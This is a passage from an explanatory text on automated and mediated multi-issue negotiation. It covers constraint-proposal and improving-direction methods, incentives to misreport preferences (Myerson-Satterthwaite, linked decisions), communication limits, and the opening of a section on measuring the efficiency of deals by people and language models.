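| 2 | 11.5 | 10.5 | |
| 3 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 4 | 11, basic | 11, improved | |
| 5 | 10.5 | 11, basic | 10.5; 11, basic |
| 6 | 11, basic, 26 days | 10.5, improved | |
| 7 | 11, basic, 25 days | 10.5, basic | |
| 8 | 11, basic, 24 days | 11, basic, 20 days | |
| 9 | 11, basic, 23 days | 11, basic, 21 days | |
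| 10 | 11, basic, 22 days | 11, basic, 22 days | offer 38 |

They reach offer 38 in 10 rounds instead of 33, and most of the 70 offers never come up. The order of the issues, which the protocol sets at random, affects the result. With design first, then price and time, the parties would need 16 rounds and arrive at offers 27 and 37 together.

All three offers are efficient, but the tree doesn't guarantee that. Li and colleagues therefore add a second phase in which the parties look for changes that would improve the first agreements for both, until they reach a Pareto-efficient one. The method needs only rankings, and it also works when preferences on one issue depend on another, as when a buyer wants a particular operating system only with a particular processor.

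## How can a mediator find efficient agreements by asking only simple questions?

A party searching alone has to guess from its partner's next offer whether its last move was in the right direction. A mediator can avoid this guesswork by asking both parties the same question and comparing their answers. Sarabando and colleagues distinguish a mediator, who cannot decide for the parties, from an arbitrator, who makes a decision that may be binding. A mediator therefore has to find terms that both parties prefer, and can do so without learning their full value functions.

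### Favourite points on a line

Two villages on an east–west road want to build a shared clinic. They lie at (0, 0) and (1, 0), measured in kilometres east and north of the western village. They must agree on two issues, how far east and how far north to build, and each wants the clinic as close as possible. The efficient sites are the points on the road between the villages. A mediator who knew this could suggest one of them, but this mediator knows only that someone has proposed (0.5, 0.3), 300 metres north of the midpoint.

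*Generating Pareto Solutions in Two-Party Negotiations by Adjusting Artificial Constraints* (Ehtamo, Hämäläinen and colleagues, 1999) describes the constraint proposal method, a way to improve on such a reference offer. The mediator draws a line through the reference offer and asks each party for its favourite point on that line. If the answers differ, the mediator turns the line and asks again.

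| Line through (0.5, 0.3) | Western village's favourite | Eastern village's favourite | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| East–west | (0, 0.3) | (1, 0.3) | 1.00 |
| At 45 degrees | (0.1, −0.1) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.71 |
| North–south | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0 |

On the north–south line, both villages choose (0.5, 0). This site is efficient and is 500 metres from each village, compared with 583 metres for the reference.

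The method works because a party's indifference curve touches the line at the party's favourite point on that line. If both parties choose the same point, their curves touch the same line there and so touch each other, which is Edgeworth's condition for a point on the contract curve. Neither party can end up worse off than at the reference, because the reference is on every line, so either party could always have chosen it.

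With three issues the mediator uses a plane instead of a line, and with more issues the higher-dimensional equivalent of a plane. In a construction contract, the mediator could present a line by asking each party how many days the work should take if every day saved adds $150 to the price. Each party considers only its own trade-offs, and the mediator coordinates the answers. Ehtamo and colleagues show that an earlier negotiation program, RAMONA, belongs to the same class of methods.

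The slope of the line acts like the price in a market, where each trader chooses the best bundle it can afford and the price adjusts until the choices are compatible. The mediator adjusts the slope until both parties choose the same point.

### Whether the right line exists

A shared favourite isn't always efficient. If the reference were (1.5, 0.3), both villages would choose (1.5, 0) on the north–south line, although both would prefer the clinic farther west. For a shared favourite to be efficient, the parties must want to leave the line on opposite sides. This condition is also sufficient when values are concave and the shared favourite is in the interior of the feasible set. The mediator can check it by asking each party which side of the line it would move to.

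In *Analysis of the constraint proposal method for two-party negotiations*, Kitti and Ehtamo (2007) give conditions under which a shared favourite is efficient. They prove that, under these conditions, a suitable line or plane exists when there are two issues or any odd number above two.

In the two-issue case, the eastern village's favourite point on the east–west line is one kilometre to the right of the western village's. If the mediator turns the line through 180 degrees, it returns to where it started but with left and right swapped, so the gap is now minus one kilometre. If the favourites move smoothly as the line turns, the gap must be zero at some angle in between, where both villages have the same favourite.

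For three issues, we can represent each plane through the reference point by the direction perpendicular to it, which is a point on a sphere. The gap between the two favourites on a plane is an arrow tangent to the sphere at that point. By the hairy ball theorem, arrows that vary smoothly over a sphere must have zero length somewhere, and the two favourites coincide on the corresponding plane.

Both arguments assume that each side's favourite contract moves smoothly as the proposed rate changes, which may not happen if values are linear. In the earlier case, management would pay 50 cents in salary for each widget added to the bonus threshold. The mediator starts from the reference of $5,200 and 1,800 widgets and proposes that each extra widget add a fixed amount to the salary. At 49 cents, management wants the highest threshold possible, and at 51 cents it wants the lowest. The union's favourite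 moves only from about 2,770 widgets to 2,830. At exactly 50 cents management is indifferent, so the mediator can suggest the union's favourite, about 2,800 widgets and $5,700. This contract is efficient, but the gap between the two favourites never closes gradually, so the mediator has to infer from the jump in management's answers that management is indifferent at a rate in between.

### Turning the line, and errors in the answers

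To look for a suitable line, the mediator can turn the current one in proportion to the gap between the answers. If the mediator starts with the east–west line and turns it by 57.3 degrees for each kilometre of gap, the gap falls from one kilometre to 540 metres, then to 30 metres, and then to a few millimetres.

A mediator who turns the line too far can repeatedly overshoot the solution. At 150 degrees per kilometre, a line one degree away from north–south would end up 1.6 degrees away on the other side, and the next turn would take it even farther. In this example, the rule converges from nearby lines if the turn is less than about 115 degrees per kilometre. Kitti and Ehtamo give general conditions for such local convergence, which applies only when the starting line is close enough to the right one.

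People also can't name their favourite point exactly. Ehtamo and colleagues try several ways of adjusting the line with both precise and imprecise answers. In the villages' case, small errors make the agreement only slightly inefficient. If each answer can be 50 metres off, the two answers might coincide on a line 5.7 degrees from north–south, which would put the clinic at about (0.47, 0.003). That is three metres from the road, and moving the clinic onto the road would bring it only about one centimetre closer to each village. The error mostly moves the agreement along the frontier, here by 30 metres in favour of the western village.

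Errors in the same direction do more harm. If both villages named a point 50 metres too far north on the correct line, the clinic would be 50 metres off the road, but even then each village would be only 2.5 metres farther from it than necessary. When answers are imprecise, the mediator should stop once the gap is no larger than the likely error, because further turns would only reflect errors in the answers.

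### Choosing the reference

The reference determines which efficient agreement the parties reach. For the villages, only its east-west position affects the agreement. A reference at (0.2, 0.3) leads to (0.2, 0), and one at (0.7, 0.3) leads to (0.7, 0). A mediator can therefore trace out the whole frontier by moving the reference steadily from west to east.

The parties can then choose from the resulting list, but they rank its options in opposite order, so they still have to bargain over who gets more. Vo and Padgham (2007), in *Searching for Joint Gains in Automated Negotiations*, instead look for one fair starting point. For each continuous issue, the mediator asks both parties for their best, worst and middling levels and uses the answers to narrow the range. The mediator then asks them to rate several levels within that range and picks the one whose two ratings are closest. For the villages,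 this would give a site near the midpoint of the road. Equal ratings indicate fairness only if the parties' scores are comparable.

With more than two parties, the mediator needs more than one line. If three villages form a triangle, a site inside it is efficient, but the directions to the villages differ, so no single line touches all three indifference curves there. In *Generating Pareto‐optimal boundary points in multiparty negotiations using constraint proposal method*, Heiskanen (2001) has the parties name their favourite contracts from different sets. Her method also allows for limits on possible agreements, such as a ban on building beside a river.

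### From a single negotiating text to improving directions

A mediator can also write a draft, ask both sides what is wrong with it, and rewrite it, so neither side has to respond to the other's demands. Roger Fisher proposed this procedure, called the single negotiating text, at the Camp David talks between Egypt and Israel in 1978. According to The Cairo Review's *Lessons from the Thirteen Days in September*, controlling the text let US President Jimmy Carter lock in gains and gradually reduce the number of disagreements. The text went through more than twenty drafts, according to a Carnegie Endowment article.

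*How to Select Fair Improving Directions in a Negotiation Model* (Ehtamo, Verkama and Hämäläinen, 1999) presents the improving-directions method, which calculates each new draft agreement for two parties and continuous issues. Each party reports the direction in which a small change to the draft would help it most. The mediator announces the direction halfway between the two, and each party says how far the draft should move in that direction. The mediator moves the draft by the shorter distance, so neither party loses, and the process repeats.

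Barzanti and Mastroleo (2012), in *An Improved Two-Party Negotiation Over Continues Issues Method Secure Against Manipulatory Behavior*, write the mediator's direction at draft x as

d = ½ · ∇u₁(x)/‖∇u₁(x)‖ + ½ · ∇u₂(x)/‖∇u₂(x)‖

where u₁ and u₂ are the parties' utilities. Dividing each gradient by its length leaves only its direction. From a draft at (0.2, 0.3), the clinic would move as follows:

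| Draft | Distance from western village | Distance from eastern village |
|---|---|---|
| (0.200, 0.300) | 0.361 | 0.854 |
| (0.269, 0.087) | 0.282 | 0.736 |
| (0.275, 0.027) | 0.276 | 0.726 |
| (0.275, 0.008) | 0.275 | 0.725 |

Both villages gain at every step, and most of the gain comes from the first step. The clinic approaches a point on the road at about 0.275, while the constraint proposal method would have moved it from the same starting point to 0.2. Both results are efficient, but the eastern village does better under the improving directions method.

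Barzanti and Mastroleo use a fishing case with larger joint gains. Two countries share a stock of 10 units, and each values its own catch and the fish left in the sea. The draft agreement lets them catch 5 and 4, leaving 1. Both countries would like the two catches to fall, and the method ends with catches of 1.14 and 1.29, leaving 7.57. Both prefer this result to the draft.

The halfway direction gives both parties the same rate of improvement relative to the fastest each could get. A variant equalises the directional derivatives, which are the points each party gains per unit of a small move. Suppose one party gains 3 points per unit moved east and nothing from moving north, while the other gains 1 point per unit moved north and nothing from moving east. The halfway direction is north-east, which gives them 2.12 and 0.71 points per unit. For equal gains, the mediator must move three units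 north for every unit east, which gives each party 0.95 points per unit. This variant requires the parties to report how strongly they feel as well as which direction they prefer, and doubling one party's scores would change the direction the mediator takes.

With three parties, the average direction can hurt one of them. If two want to go east and the third north-west, the average points roughly east-north-east, which the third dislikes. A move north-north-east would help all three. *Searching for Joint Gains in Multi-Party Negotiations* (Ehtamo, Kettunen and Hämäläinen, 2001) extends the method to such cases, and the mediator still creates joint gains step by step.

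### When the two directions almost cancel out

A short enough move in the halfway direction can't hurt either party unless their two favourite directions are exactly opposite. This holds even when the directions are more than 90 degrees apart, the case in which Vo and Padgham worry that one party could be hurt. But the gains shrink as the angle grows, and at 170 degrees each party gains at only 9% of its fastest rate. The halfway direction can also lead out of the feasible set if the draft is already on its edge.

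In both situations, Vo and Padgham have the mediator hold one party's value constant and raise the other's. The mediator first moves along the tangent to the first party's indifference curve, which approximates the curve well over short distances. Because a curved indifference curve bends away from its tangent, the mediator then corrects the draft to restore the first party's original value. From (0.2, 0.3), the directions to the two villages are 103 degrees apart. If the western village's distance stayed at 361 metres, the clinic could move to (0.361, 0), and the eastern village would get the entire gain. The mediator therefore keeps track of past gains when deciding whose value to raise next.

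They prove that if the sequence of drafts is bounded, it converges to a weakly Pareto optimal agreement. Such an agreement, like offer 8, can be weakly dominated but not strictly dominated.

### What the answers reveal

Ehtamo and colleagues stress that their procedure requires relatively simple answers and reveals little private information to the mediator. How much the answers reveal depends on what the mediator already knows. A mediator who knew that each village cared only about distance could locate both favourite sites after two questions. The western village's answer on the east–west line shows that its ideal site is on the north–south line through (0, 0.3). Its answer on the 45-degree line places the site on a second line, which crosses that north–south line at (0, 0).

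The parties can also learn about each other from the mediator's announcements. Barzanti and Mastroleo note that a party can double the announced direction and subtract its own to recover the partner's. From the draft at (0.2, 0.3), the mediator announces (0.191, −0.592). The western village reported (−0.555, −0.832), so it can infer that the eastern village reported (0.936, −0.351). That direction defines a line through the draft. An announcement from another draft gives a second line, and the two lines cross at the eastern village's ideal. In the fishing case, a single announcement reveals how much the other country cares about the remaining stock.

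A party can collect more such measurements by asking for very short moves, and can use what it learns to answer untruthfully to its own advantage. To counter this, Barzanti and Mastroleo have each party report a random direction that is right only on average. The mediator combines the two reports as before, and a party that dislikes the result asks for a move of zero. The process stops after a set number of failures in a row.

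If each try has a chance ε of helping both parties, the probability of M failures in a row is (1 − ε)^M, or about 3% when ε = 0.5 and M = 5. In simulations of the fishing case, stopping after five failures in a row left the agreement at an average of 1.6% of the original draft's distance from the frontier. The chance of success falls as the draft approaches the frontier, because fewer directions help both parties, so the process tends to stop slightly short of the frontier.

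### Bargaining along one line at a time

Constraint proposals and improving directions find joint gains, but the starting point largely determines who receives them. *A Pareto Optimal Model for Automated Multi-attribute Negotiations* (Lai, Sycara and Li, 2007) lets the parties bargain over the starting point too. In each period, they negotiate along one base line through the space of contracts, rather than over many issues at once. A party uses its beliefs about the partner to choose a base offer on the line, then searches for an efficient contract that improves on it.

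In the earlier sale with a price, a delivery time and a warranty, for example, the base line could run from the seller's favourite contract ($250, 14 days, 3 months) to the buyer's ($100, 1 day, 24 months). The parties then have to negotiate only one number, which is how far along the line to go. The halfway point splits every issue evenly and is worth 0.5 to each party. The enhancement step can replace it with the efficient contract ($250, 1 day, 24 months), which is worth 0.6 to each.

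As with the programs of Somefun and colleagues, a party can bargain hard over its share while searching separately for joint gains. The model's agreements approach the efficient frontier asymptotically but may not reach it in a fixed number of steps.

*A General Model for Pareto Optimal Multi-Attribute Negotiations* (Lai, Li and Sycara, 2008) includes a mediator in the negotiation. The model is meant to handle nonlinear preferences and parties who have no explicit value function, such as a car buyer who has not scored every accessory. *An Application of Automated Mediation to International Climate Treaty Negotiation* (Ding, Gerst and colleagues, 2015) applies a later version of this framework to climate treaties.

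### Improving a deal already signed

Nelson and Amstore can improve on offer 44 without reopening their whole negotiation. Raiffa proposed a procedure for this in *Post-settlement settlements*. Weiss explains in *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?* that the parties pause before carrying out the agreement to ask whether they can improve it. The signed deal stands unless both accept a replacement.

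The signed deal therefore sets each party's new reservation value, at 63 points for Nelson and 54 for Amstore. Six of the other 69 offers are better for both. If a mediator who knew nothing about their preferences suggested those 69 in random order, it would take ten suggestions on average to find one of the six. Each party would only have to say privately whether it preferred each suggestion to the signed deal.

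The mediator would have to change at least two issues at once, because any change to a single issue helps one party and hurts the other. This conflict also limits what a mediator can learn by asking about one issue at a time. *Multilateral Mediated Negotiation Protocols with Feedback* describes a mediator that asks only whether a change is better, worse or the same. If a party prefers a new level, the mediator scores it one point higher than the old one, and it revises the scores when answers conflict. These scores rank the levels but don't measure how much better one is than another. If the price drops from 11.5 to 11, Nelson loses 15 points and Amstore gains 20, but the mediator would record a loss of one point for Nelson and a gain of one for Amstore.

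The first improvement may also be inefficient, as offer 28 is, so the mediator should keep looking after each success. The order of suggestions affects how much each party gains. Offer 27 would give Nelson 1 point more than the signed deal and Amstore 13 more, while offer 40 would give Nelson 14 more and Amstore 3 more. Both offers are efficient, so the search ends once the parties accept either one. Nelson might refuse offer 27 in the hope of something better.

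A signed deal can also serve as the starting point for the other methods. Ehtamo and Hämäläinen (2001), in *Interactive Multiple-Criteria Methods for Reaching Pareto Optimal Agreements in Negotiations*, compare constraint proposals with improving directions and consider using them together. With either method, if the deal is the reference or the first draft and both parties answer truthfully and accurately, neither ends up worse off than under the deal.

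### Choosing a method

The methods differ in how much a party has to work out and disclose in each round. With n issues, the demands are:

| Method | Question to each party | Answer per round | Suitable issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint proposals | Which point on this line or plane is your favourite? | n − 1 numbers | Continuous |
| Improving directions | Which way should the draft move, and how far? | n − 1 numbers for the direction, 1 for the distance | Continuous |
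| Base lines | Where on this line would you settle? | 1 number, plus what the enhancement requires | Mainly continuous |
| Post-settlement settlement | Do you prefer this contract to the signed one? | Yes or no | Any |

Yes-or-no questions are easy to answer, but each answer reveals little, so the mediator may need to ask many. A negotiator's favourite point on a plane reveals more but is harder to name, especially when the plane involves ten issues. Preferred directions may be even harder for people to give, because they would have to compare small changes in every issue, but a program with a value function can calculate them immediately.

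The first two methods must treat discrete issues separately, because a mediator can't move an issue such as design a tenth of the way from "basic" to "improved". Vo and Padgham settle the discrete issues before the continuous ones. The parties give the mediator their full value functions for these issues, and the mediator picks the levels that maximise the sum, the product or the smaller of the two parties' values.

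This discloses much more than a simple question would, and settling issues separately can commit the parties to a bad choice. Each design is worth 0 points to either Nelson or Amstore, so the product of their values and the smaller of their values are 0 for both designs, and neither rule favors one over the other. If the mediator picked the improved design and the parties later agreed on a price of 11 or more, the contract would be inefficient.

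With only two designs, the mediator could instead treat price and time as continuous, search for an agreement under each design, and let the parties compare the results. The mediator would need more than a million such searches for twenty yes-or-no issues.

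## Do the parties have reason to reveal their preferences truthfully?

Often they don't. Suppose a mediator asks Nelson and Amstore for their weights and picks the contract with the highest total reported value. If both are honest, offers 25 and 39 tie at 136. Amstore's true weights are 0.70 for price, 0.10 for design and 0.20 for time, but suppose it reports 0.75, 0.05 and 0.20:

| Offer | Nelson | Amstore, true | Total | Amstore, reported | Reported total |
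|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 60 | 76 | 136 | 80.3 | 140.3 |
| 39 | 75 | 61 | 136 | 64.2 | 139.2 |

The mediator now picks offer 25, which is worth 15 points more to Amstore than offer 39. Amstore loses nothing by lying, because the lie takes weight away from design, and both offers have the basic design that Nelson wants. Offer 25 is still efficient, so the lie only moves value from Nelson to Amstore.

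### When both parties misreport

The mediator's choice is efficient for the reported scores. If both reports are false, it may be inefficient for the true ones:

| | Amstore honest | Amstore reports 0.71, 0.205, 0.085 |
|---|---|---|
| Nelson honest | Offer 25 (60/76) or 39 (75/61) | Offer 19 (42/82) |
| Nelson reports 0.82, 0.11, 0.07 | Offer 52 (87/43) | Offer 46 (70/51) |

Leaving ties aside, if the partner reports honestly, each of these lies gets the party telling it the most it can get by misreporting its weights to the mediator. Each lie also gets that party more than honesty would if the partner lies. But when both lie, the mediator picks offer 46, although offer 39 would give Nelson 5 points more and Amstore 10 more. Nelson has understated how much he cares about design and Amstore has overstated how much it cares, so the mediator gives Amstore the improved design even though the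 basic one is worth twice as much to Nelson.

If Amstore knew about Nelson's lie, it could do better by reporting 0.72, 0.115 and 0.165, which would get it offer 31 (52/73). That offer is also inefficient, because offer 25 is better for both parties.

Sarabando and colleagues argue that manipulation is likely to harm the manipulator in the end. If a party rejects a good suggestion in the hope of a better one, the mediator treats the refusal as true, rules out the party's real preferences, and may then suggest something worse. The lie could also be detected. If the mediator knows how Amstore values the levels within each issue, Amstore's earlier offers already imply that it prefers offer 39 to offer 44, so denying this would leave no admissible weights.

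Their argument is convincing for a party that can't predict the mediator's next suggestion, but weaker for one that knows its partner's scores and can calculate the effect of a lie in advance. The partner's right to refuse gives some protection against such a lie. If the parties had already signed offer 44, Nelson would reject offer 25, and Amstore might be left with 54 points instead of the 61 it could have had from offer 39.

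### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

A different procedure might seem able to remove the reason to lie. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, prove that, even in a simple sale, no procedure can do this without losing some worthwhile deals. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- A seller owns one indivisible object that a buyer may want. Both are risk-neutral and can pay in money.
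- Each party knows its own valuation but not the other's. The valuations are independent, and each can fall anywhere in a known range.
- The two ranges overlap, so a trade may or may not be worthwhile.
- A party that knows its own valuation can refuse to take part if it expects to lose.
- No outsider adds money.

Under these assumptions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the parties trade exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

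The theorem covers every procedure because of the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a mediator could ask the parties for their valuations, work out what each would have done in that equilibrium, and carry out the result. If a party could gain by lying to the mediator, it could also have gained by behaving differently in the original game, which equilibrium rules out. So it is enough to show that no procedure in which honest reporting is an equilibrium can be fully efficient.

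Suppose both valuations are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A buyer with valuation v can imitate one with a slightly lower valuation, v − δ. If the procedure is efficient, the imitator gets the object with probability v − δ and values it δ more than the buyer it imitates. For truthful reporting to be worthwhile, the buyer's expected gain must therefore rise at a rate of v as v rises, so it must be at least v²/2, which averages 1/6. By the same reasoning, the seller must also gain at least 1/6 on average. Together they need at least 1/3, but efficient trade creates an average gain of only 1/6, so an outsider would have to supply at least another 1/6.

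Without a subsidy, the best the parties can do is trade only when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. Their expected gain is then 9/64, about 84% of the possible 1/6. They miss 44% of the worthwhile trades, but only those with the smallest gains.

A game studied by Chatterjee and Samuelson achieves this result. Both parties name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average. In equilibrium, a seller with valuation 0.4 asks for 0.52 and a buyer with valuation 0.6 offers 0.48, so they don't trade and miss a gain of 0.2. A fixed price of 1/2, which each party can only accept or refuse, would remove any reason to lie whatever the parties believe about each other, but its expected gain is lower, at 1/8.

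The result depends on which valuations are possible and on the parties being risk neutral. Suppose the seller's valuation is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 is then efficient, because both accept it when their valuations are 1 and 3, the only case where trade is worthwhile. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that efficient trade is also possible if the parties are sufficiently averse to risk, or if their wealth affects their valuations strongly enough.

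### What changes with several issues

The theorem doesn't apply directly to Nelson and Amstore, because they have a finite list of offers and no separate payment that both value at a constant rate. But the revelation principle still applies to them. However many issues they discuss, some procedure that gives both a reason to be honest would do at least as well as any equilibrium they could reach by bargaining.

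Adding issues doesn't necessarily make honesty easier to induce. Suppose a seller has two objects, all the valuations are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and values are additive. Efficient trade creates an average gain of 1/3, but inducing the parties to report their valuations truthfully requires 2/3, which leaves a shortfall of 1/3. Both the gain and the shortfall are twice what they would be with one object.

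Interactions between issues can change this. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, study two parties, two different assets and payments in money. Each party has separate private valuations for the first asset, the second and the pair. The assets are complements if the pair is worth more than the sum of its parts and substitutes if it is worth less. Whether full efficiency is possible also depends on who owns the assets at the start:

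| | One party owns both | Each party owns one |
|---|---|---|
| Complements | Impossible | Possible |
| Substitutes | Possible | Impossible |

"Possible" means that an efficient procedure exists for some distributions of valuations, not for all of them.

Suppose each party owns one patent, worth at most 1 to its owner by itself, while the pair is worth between 2 and 3 to either party. A mediator can auction the pair, with the higher bidder paying the other's bid. Both can safely bid their true valuations, because a party's own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. The auction raises at least 2, enough to pay each party 1 for its patent, so neither loses by taking part.

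If one party already owns both patents, selling them is like selling a single object, and the earlier impossibility result applies again. The result for substitutes under single ownership holds only if owning both assets can be worse than owning one, as when a patent carries maintenance fees that the owner can't avoid.

Parties can also choose how much to trade, not just whether to trade. McKelvey and Page (2000), in *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*, extend the theorem to such cases. They find that agreements stay too close to the status quo on average when utilities are quadratic in the amount traded and the private information is uniformly distributed.

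### Efficient at what moment?

Private information makes "efficient" ambiguous. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compare six concepts, which differ in when one judges the parties' welfare and in whether one takes account of their incentives to lie. The concepts apply to a decision rule, which assigns an outcome to every combination of preferences the parties might have:

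- A rule is ex ante efficient if, before the parties learn their own preferences, no other rule would raise one party's expected value without lowering the other's.
- It is interim efficient if, once each party knows only its own preferences, no other rule would be better for a party with some possible preferences without being worse for a party with others.
- It is ex post efficient if, once all the preferences are known, no other outcome dominates the one it selects.

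The 70 offers were judged by ex post Pareto efficiency. The rule of trading only when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4 is ex ante efficient among rules that keep the parties honest and willing to take part. It isn't ex post efficient, because it prevents a trade between a seller who values the item at 0.4 and a buyer who values it at 0.6.

A negotiator who knows its own preferences but not its partner's can aim for interim efficiency, subject to the incentive constraints, but can't count on ex post efficiency. The parties can still look for improvements after they sign, though if they expect to do so, they may hold back information in the first round.

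Parties can achieve full efficiency without a subsidy if they commit to a rule before learning their preferences. Myerson and Satterthwaite point to one such rule, by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet. In the uniform example, each party could expect to gain 1/12 by agreeing to it in advance. But a buyer who then learned that its valuation was below 0.41 would expect a loss and want to withdraw, so the agreement has to bind both parties from the start. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules* (Crawford, 1985) examines how this timing limits what contracts can achieve.

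Holmstrom and Myerson give an example in which the parties might unanimously reject a rule even though it is efficient given the incentive constraints. They call a rule durable if it is not vulnerable to this kind of rejection.

### Settling issues together or separately

*Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines*, by Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, compares three procedures: negotiating all the issues as one package, negotiating groups of issues simultaneously but independently, and negotiating the groups in sequence. Each issue is a pie that shrinks with every round, and the parties take turns making offers.

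In one of their examples, three pies are worth 1, 2 and 3 to party A and 1, 0.5 and 0.25 to party B. There are two rounds, and the pies halve in size after the first. B could take everything in the second round, so A must offer it half of the pies' original value in the first:

| Procedure | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| All three issues as a package | 5.125 | 0.875 |
| Issues 1 and 2 together, issue 3 separately | 3.75 | 0.875 |
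| Each issue separately | 3 | 0.875 |

When the issues are negotiated as a package, A gives B its share entirely from the first pie, the one B values most compared with how much A values it. When the issues are negotiated separately, A has to give B half of every pie. A makes the first offer, so it keeps all the extra value from the package. Fatima and colleagues rank sequential bargaining last because the later pies shrink before the parties get to them.

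They find the package best for each party under uncertainty as well, and call its outcome Pareto optimal. But this holds only for expected values. In another of their examples, two pies are worth 1 and 2 to A. There is a 90% chance that they are worth 5 and 1 to B, and a 10% chance that B values them as A does. A can make either of two offers:

| A's offer | A gets if B accepts | B gets if its values are 5 and 1 | B gets if its values are 1 and 2 |
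|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 2/5 of the first pie and all of the second | 2.4 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Keep none of the first pie and 3/4 of the second | 1.5 | 5.25 | 1.5 |

The first offer has the higher expected value for A, 0.9 × 2.4 = 2.16. But if B has the less likely preferences, it refuses and takes both shrunken pies in the second round. A then gets nothing and B gets 1.5, although the second offer would have given each of them 1.5.

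A can't avoid the problem by proposing both contracts and letting B choose. If B's values are 5 and 1, B would pretend to have the other preferences, because the second contract is worth 5.25 to B and the first is worth only 3.

### Linking many decisions

*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein, 2007) shows that parties who face the same kind of decision many times can discourage exaggeration without paying each other. The parties report their preferences for each decision, but they must report each preference as often as it is known to occur.

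Suppose Nelson and Amstore are building many stores and disagree about the design of each one. For each party, getting its way on a store is worth either 3 points or 1, with equal probability, and only that party knows which. If the mediator decides a single store by asking who cares more, both will claim 3. The mediator then has to toss a coin, and the average gain is 2 points per store. If the party with more at stake always got its way, the average would be 2.5.

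Now suppose each party must claim high stakes for exactly half of the stores. A false claim on one store uses up a claim the party could have made on another, so each does best to claim the stores it cares about most. The average gain per store is 2.25 points with two stores and about 2.46 with 100. It stays slightly below 2.5 because a party whose stakes are high on 54 of the 100 stores, for example, has to report low stakes on four of them.

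According to Figueroa and Skreta, such results rely on having many independent decisions, so that the law of large numbers applies, and on the parties trying to carry out a rule that is ex ante efficient. For the quota to work, the parties must also know how often each preference occurs and value the decisions separately. If Nelson had high stakes in 70% of the stores, a quota of half would force him to misreport his stakes in many of them.

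Nelson and Amstore's three issues don't meet these conditions, because they are different decisions within one contract. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 links the issues weakly, since a party that exaggerates one issue's weight has to understate another's. But with only three issues, Amstore could easily understate the weight of one it was going to lose anyway.

The method also becomes harder to use when decisions arrive one at a time. Guo and Horner (2015) study how to allocate a resource over time when only one party knows how useful it is and payments aren't allowed. That party has an incentive to claim the resource now even if it might be more useful later.

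### Can random answers prevent manipulation?

In the improving-directions method, a mediator moves a draft in a direction between those the two parties prefer. Barzanti and Mastroleo show that lying can pay here too. In their fishing case, the first country can gain by claiming to care less about the remaining stock than it does:

| Reports | First country's utility | Second country's utility |
|---|---|---|
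| Both honest | 8.23 | 4.98 |
| Only the first lies | 8.34 | 4.77 |
| Both lie | 8.06 | 4.94 |

The parties face a prisoner's dilemma. Each has reason to lie about its preferences whatever the other does, but when both lie, both end up worse off than if they had both been honest.

Barzanti and Mastroleo call their version stochastically strategy-proof. In it, the reported directions are random but right on average. A method is strategy-proof if a party always does best by negotiating with its real preferences. But they only prove results about when the method stops, and don't prove that honesty is a party's best choice.

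A party can choose random directions that average to a false preference, and the mediator can't tell. If both countries' random directions vary only slightly around their averages, the drafts follow almost the same path as in the original method, so the first country's lie should still raise its utility from about 8.23 to about 8.34. The method therefore isn't strategy-proof in general.

Randomness does make it harder for a party to learn its partner's preferences and tailor a lie to them. Barzanti and Mastroleo also report that their method ends closer to the frontier than the original method does when parties lie. That comparison is unfair to the original, because it assumes that parties who would lie under the old method report honestly on average under the new one.

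### The cost of communication

Even honest parties may have too much information to exchange. Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal proved in 2006 that, when preferences over indivisible items can take any form, the communication needed to find an efficient division can grow exponentially with the number of items. This limit would remain even with unlimited computing time.

Suppose parties A and B are dividing ten items. Each values any bundle of six or more items at 1 point and any bundle of four or fewer at 0. A bundle of exactly five can be worth either, and each party has a private list of values for all 252 such bundles. Suppose also that the lists are opposites, so that whenever A values five items at 1, B values the other five at 0, and vice versa. Every division then gives one party a point and the other nothing. But changing a single value in one list could allow a division that gives both a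 point, so the parties can't safely leave any bundle out.

No procedure can avoid this. Suppose two different pairs of opposite lists led to the same messages and the same division. Each party sees only its own list, so the messages and the division would also be the same if A had its list from one pair and B from the other. In at least one of these two mixed cases, some division gives both parties a point, and an efficient procedure has to find one. But that division would give both parties nothing in the other mixed case, where giving all the items to A would be better. Each of the 2²⁵² pairs of opposite lists therefore needs its own sequence of messages, so in the worst case the parties must exchange at least 252 yes-or-no answers.

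With 20 items the minimum rises to 184,756 answers, and with 50 it is more than 126 trillion. The parties need far less communication if they know their preferences have a simpler form. If their values are additive, each party can describe its preferences for 50 items with 50 numbers.

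## How often do people and AI agents reach efficient agreements?

In most experiments that score agreements exactly, people and language models usually miss some of the possible joint gain. The reported share of efficient deals ranges from below 1% to more than half. Much of that variation comes from differences in the tasks and measures, so the rates are weaker evidence about the negotiators than they seem.

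### Three measures of efficiency

Researchers can count the share of deals that lie on the Pareto frontier, measure how far each deal lies from it, or work out what share of the largest possible joint value the parties missed. These measures can disagree, as four of Nelson and Amstore's offers show:

| Offer | Nelson/Amstore | On the frontier | Distance to nearest efficient offer | Joint value lost |
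|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0/100 | yes | 0 | 26% |
| 28 | 65/60 | no | 5.0 | 8% |
| 39 | 75/61 | yes | 0 | 0% |
| 44 | 63/54 | no | 11.2 | 14% |

Pairs who always signed offer 1 would have a frontier rate of 100%, but they would lose more than three times as much joint value as pairs who always signed offer 28, which is not on the frontier.

The frontier rate does not measure how far an agreement falls short of the frontier. The distance to the frontier does, but like joint value, it depends on the scale of each party's scores. If Nelson's scores were doubled, the efficient offer nearest to offer 44 would be offer 27 instead of offer 37. Researchers also differ in whether they leave failed talks out of the average or count them as zero.

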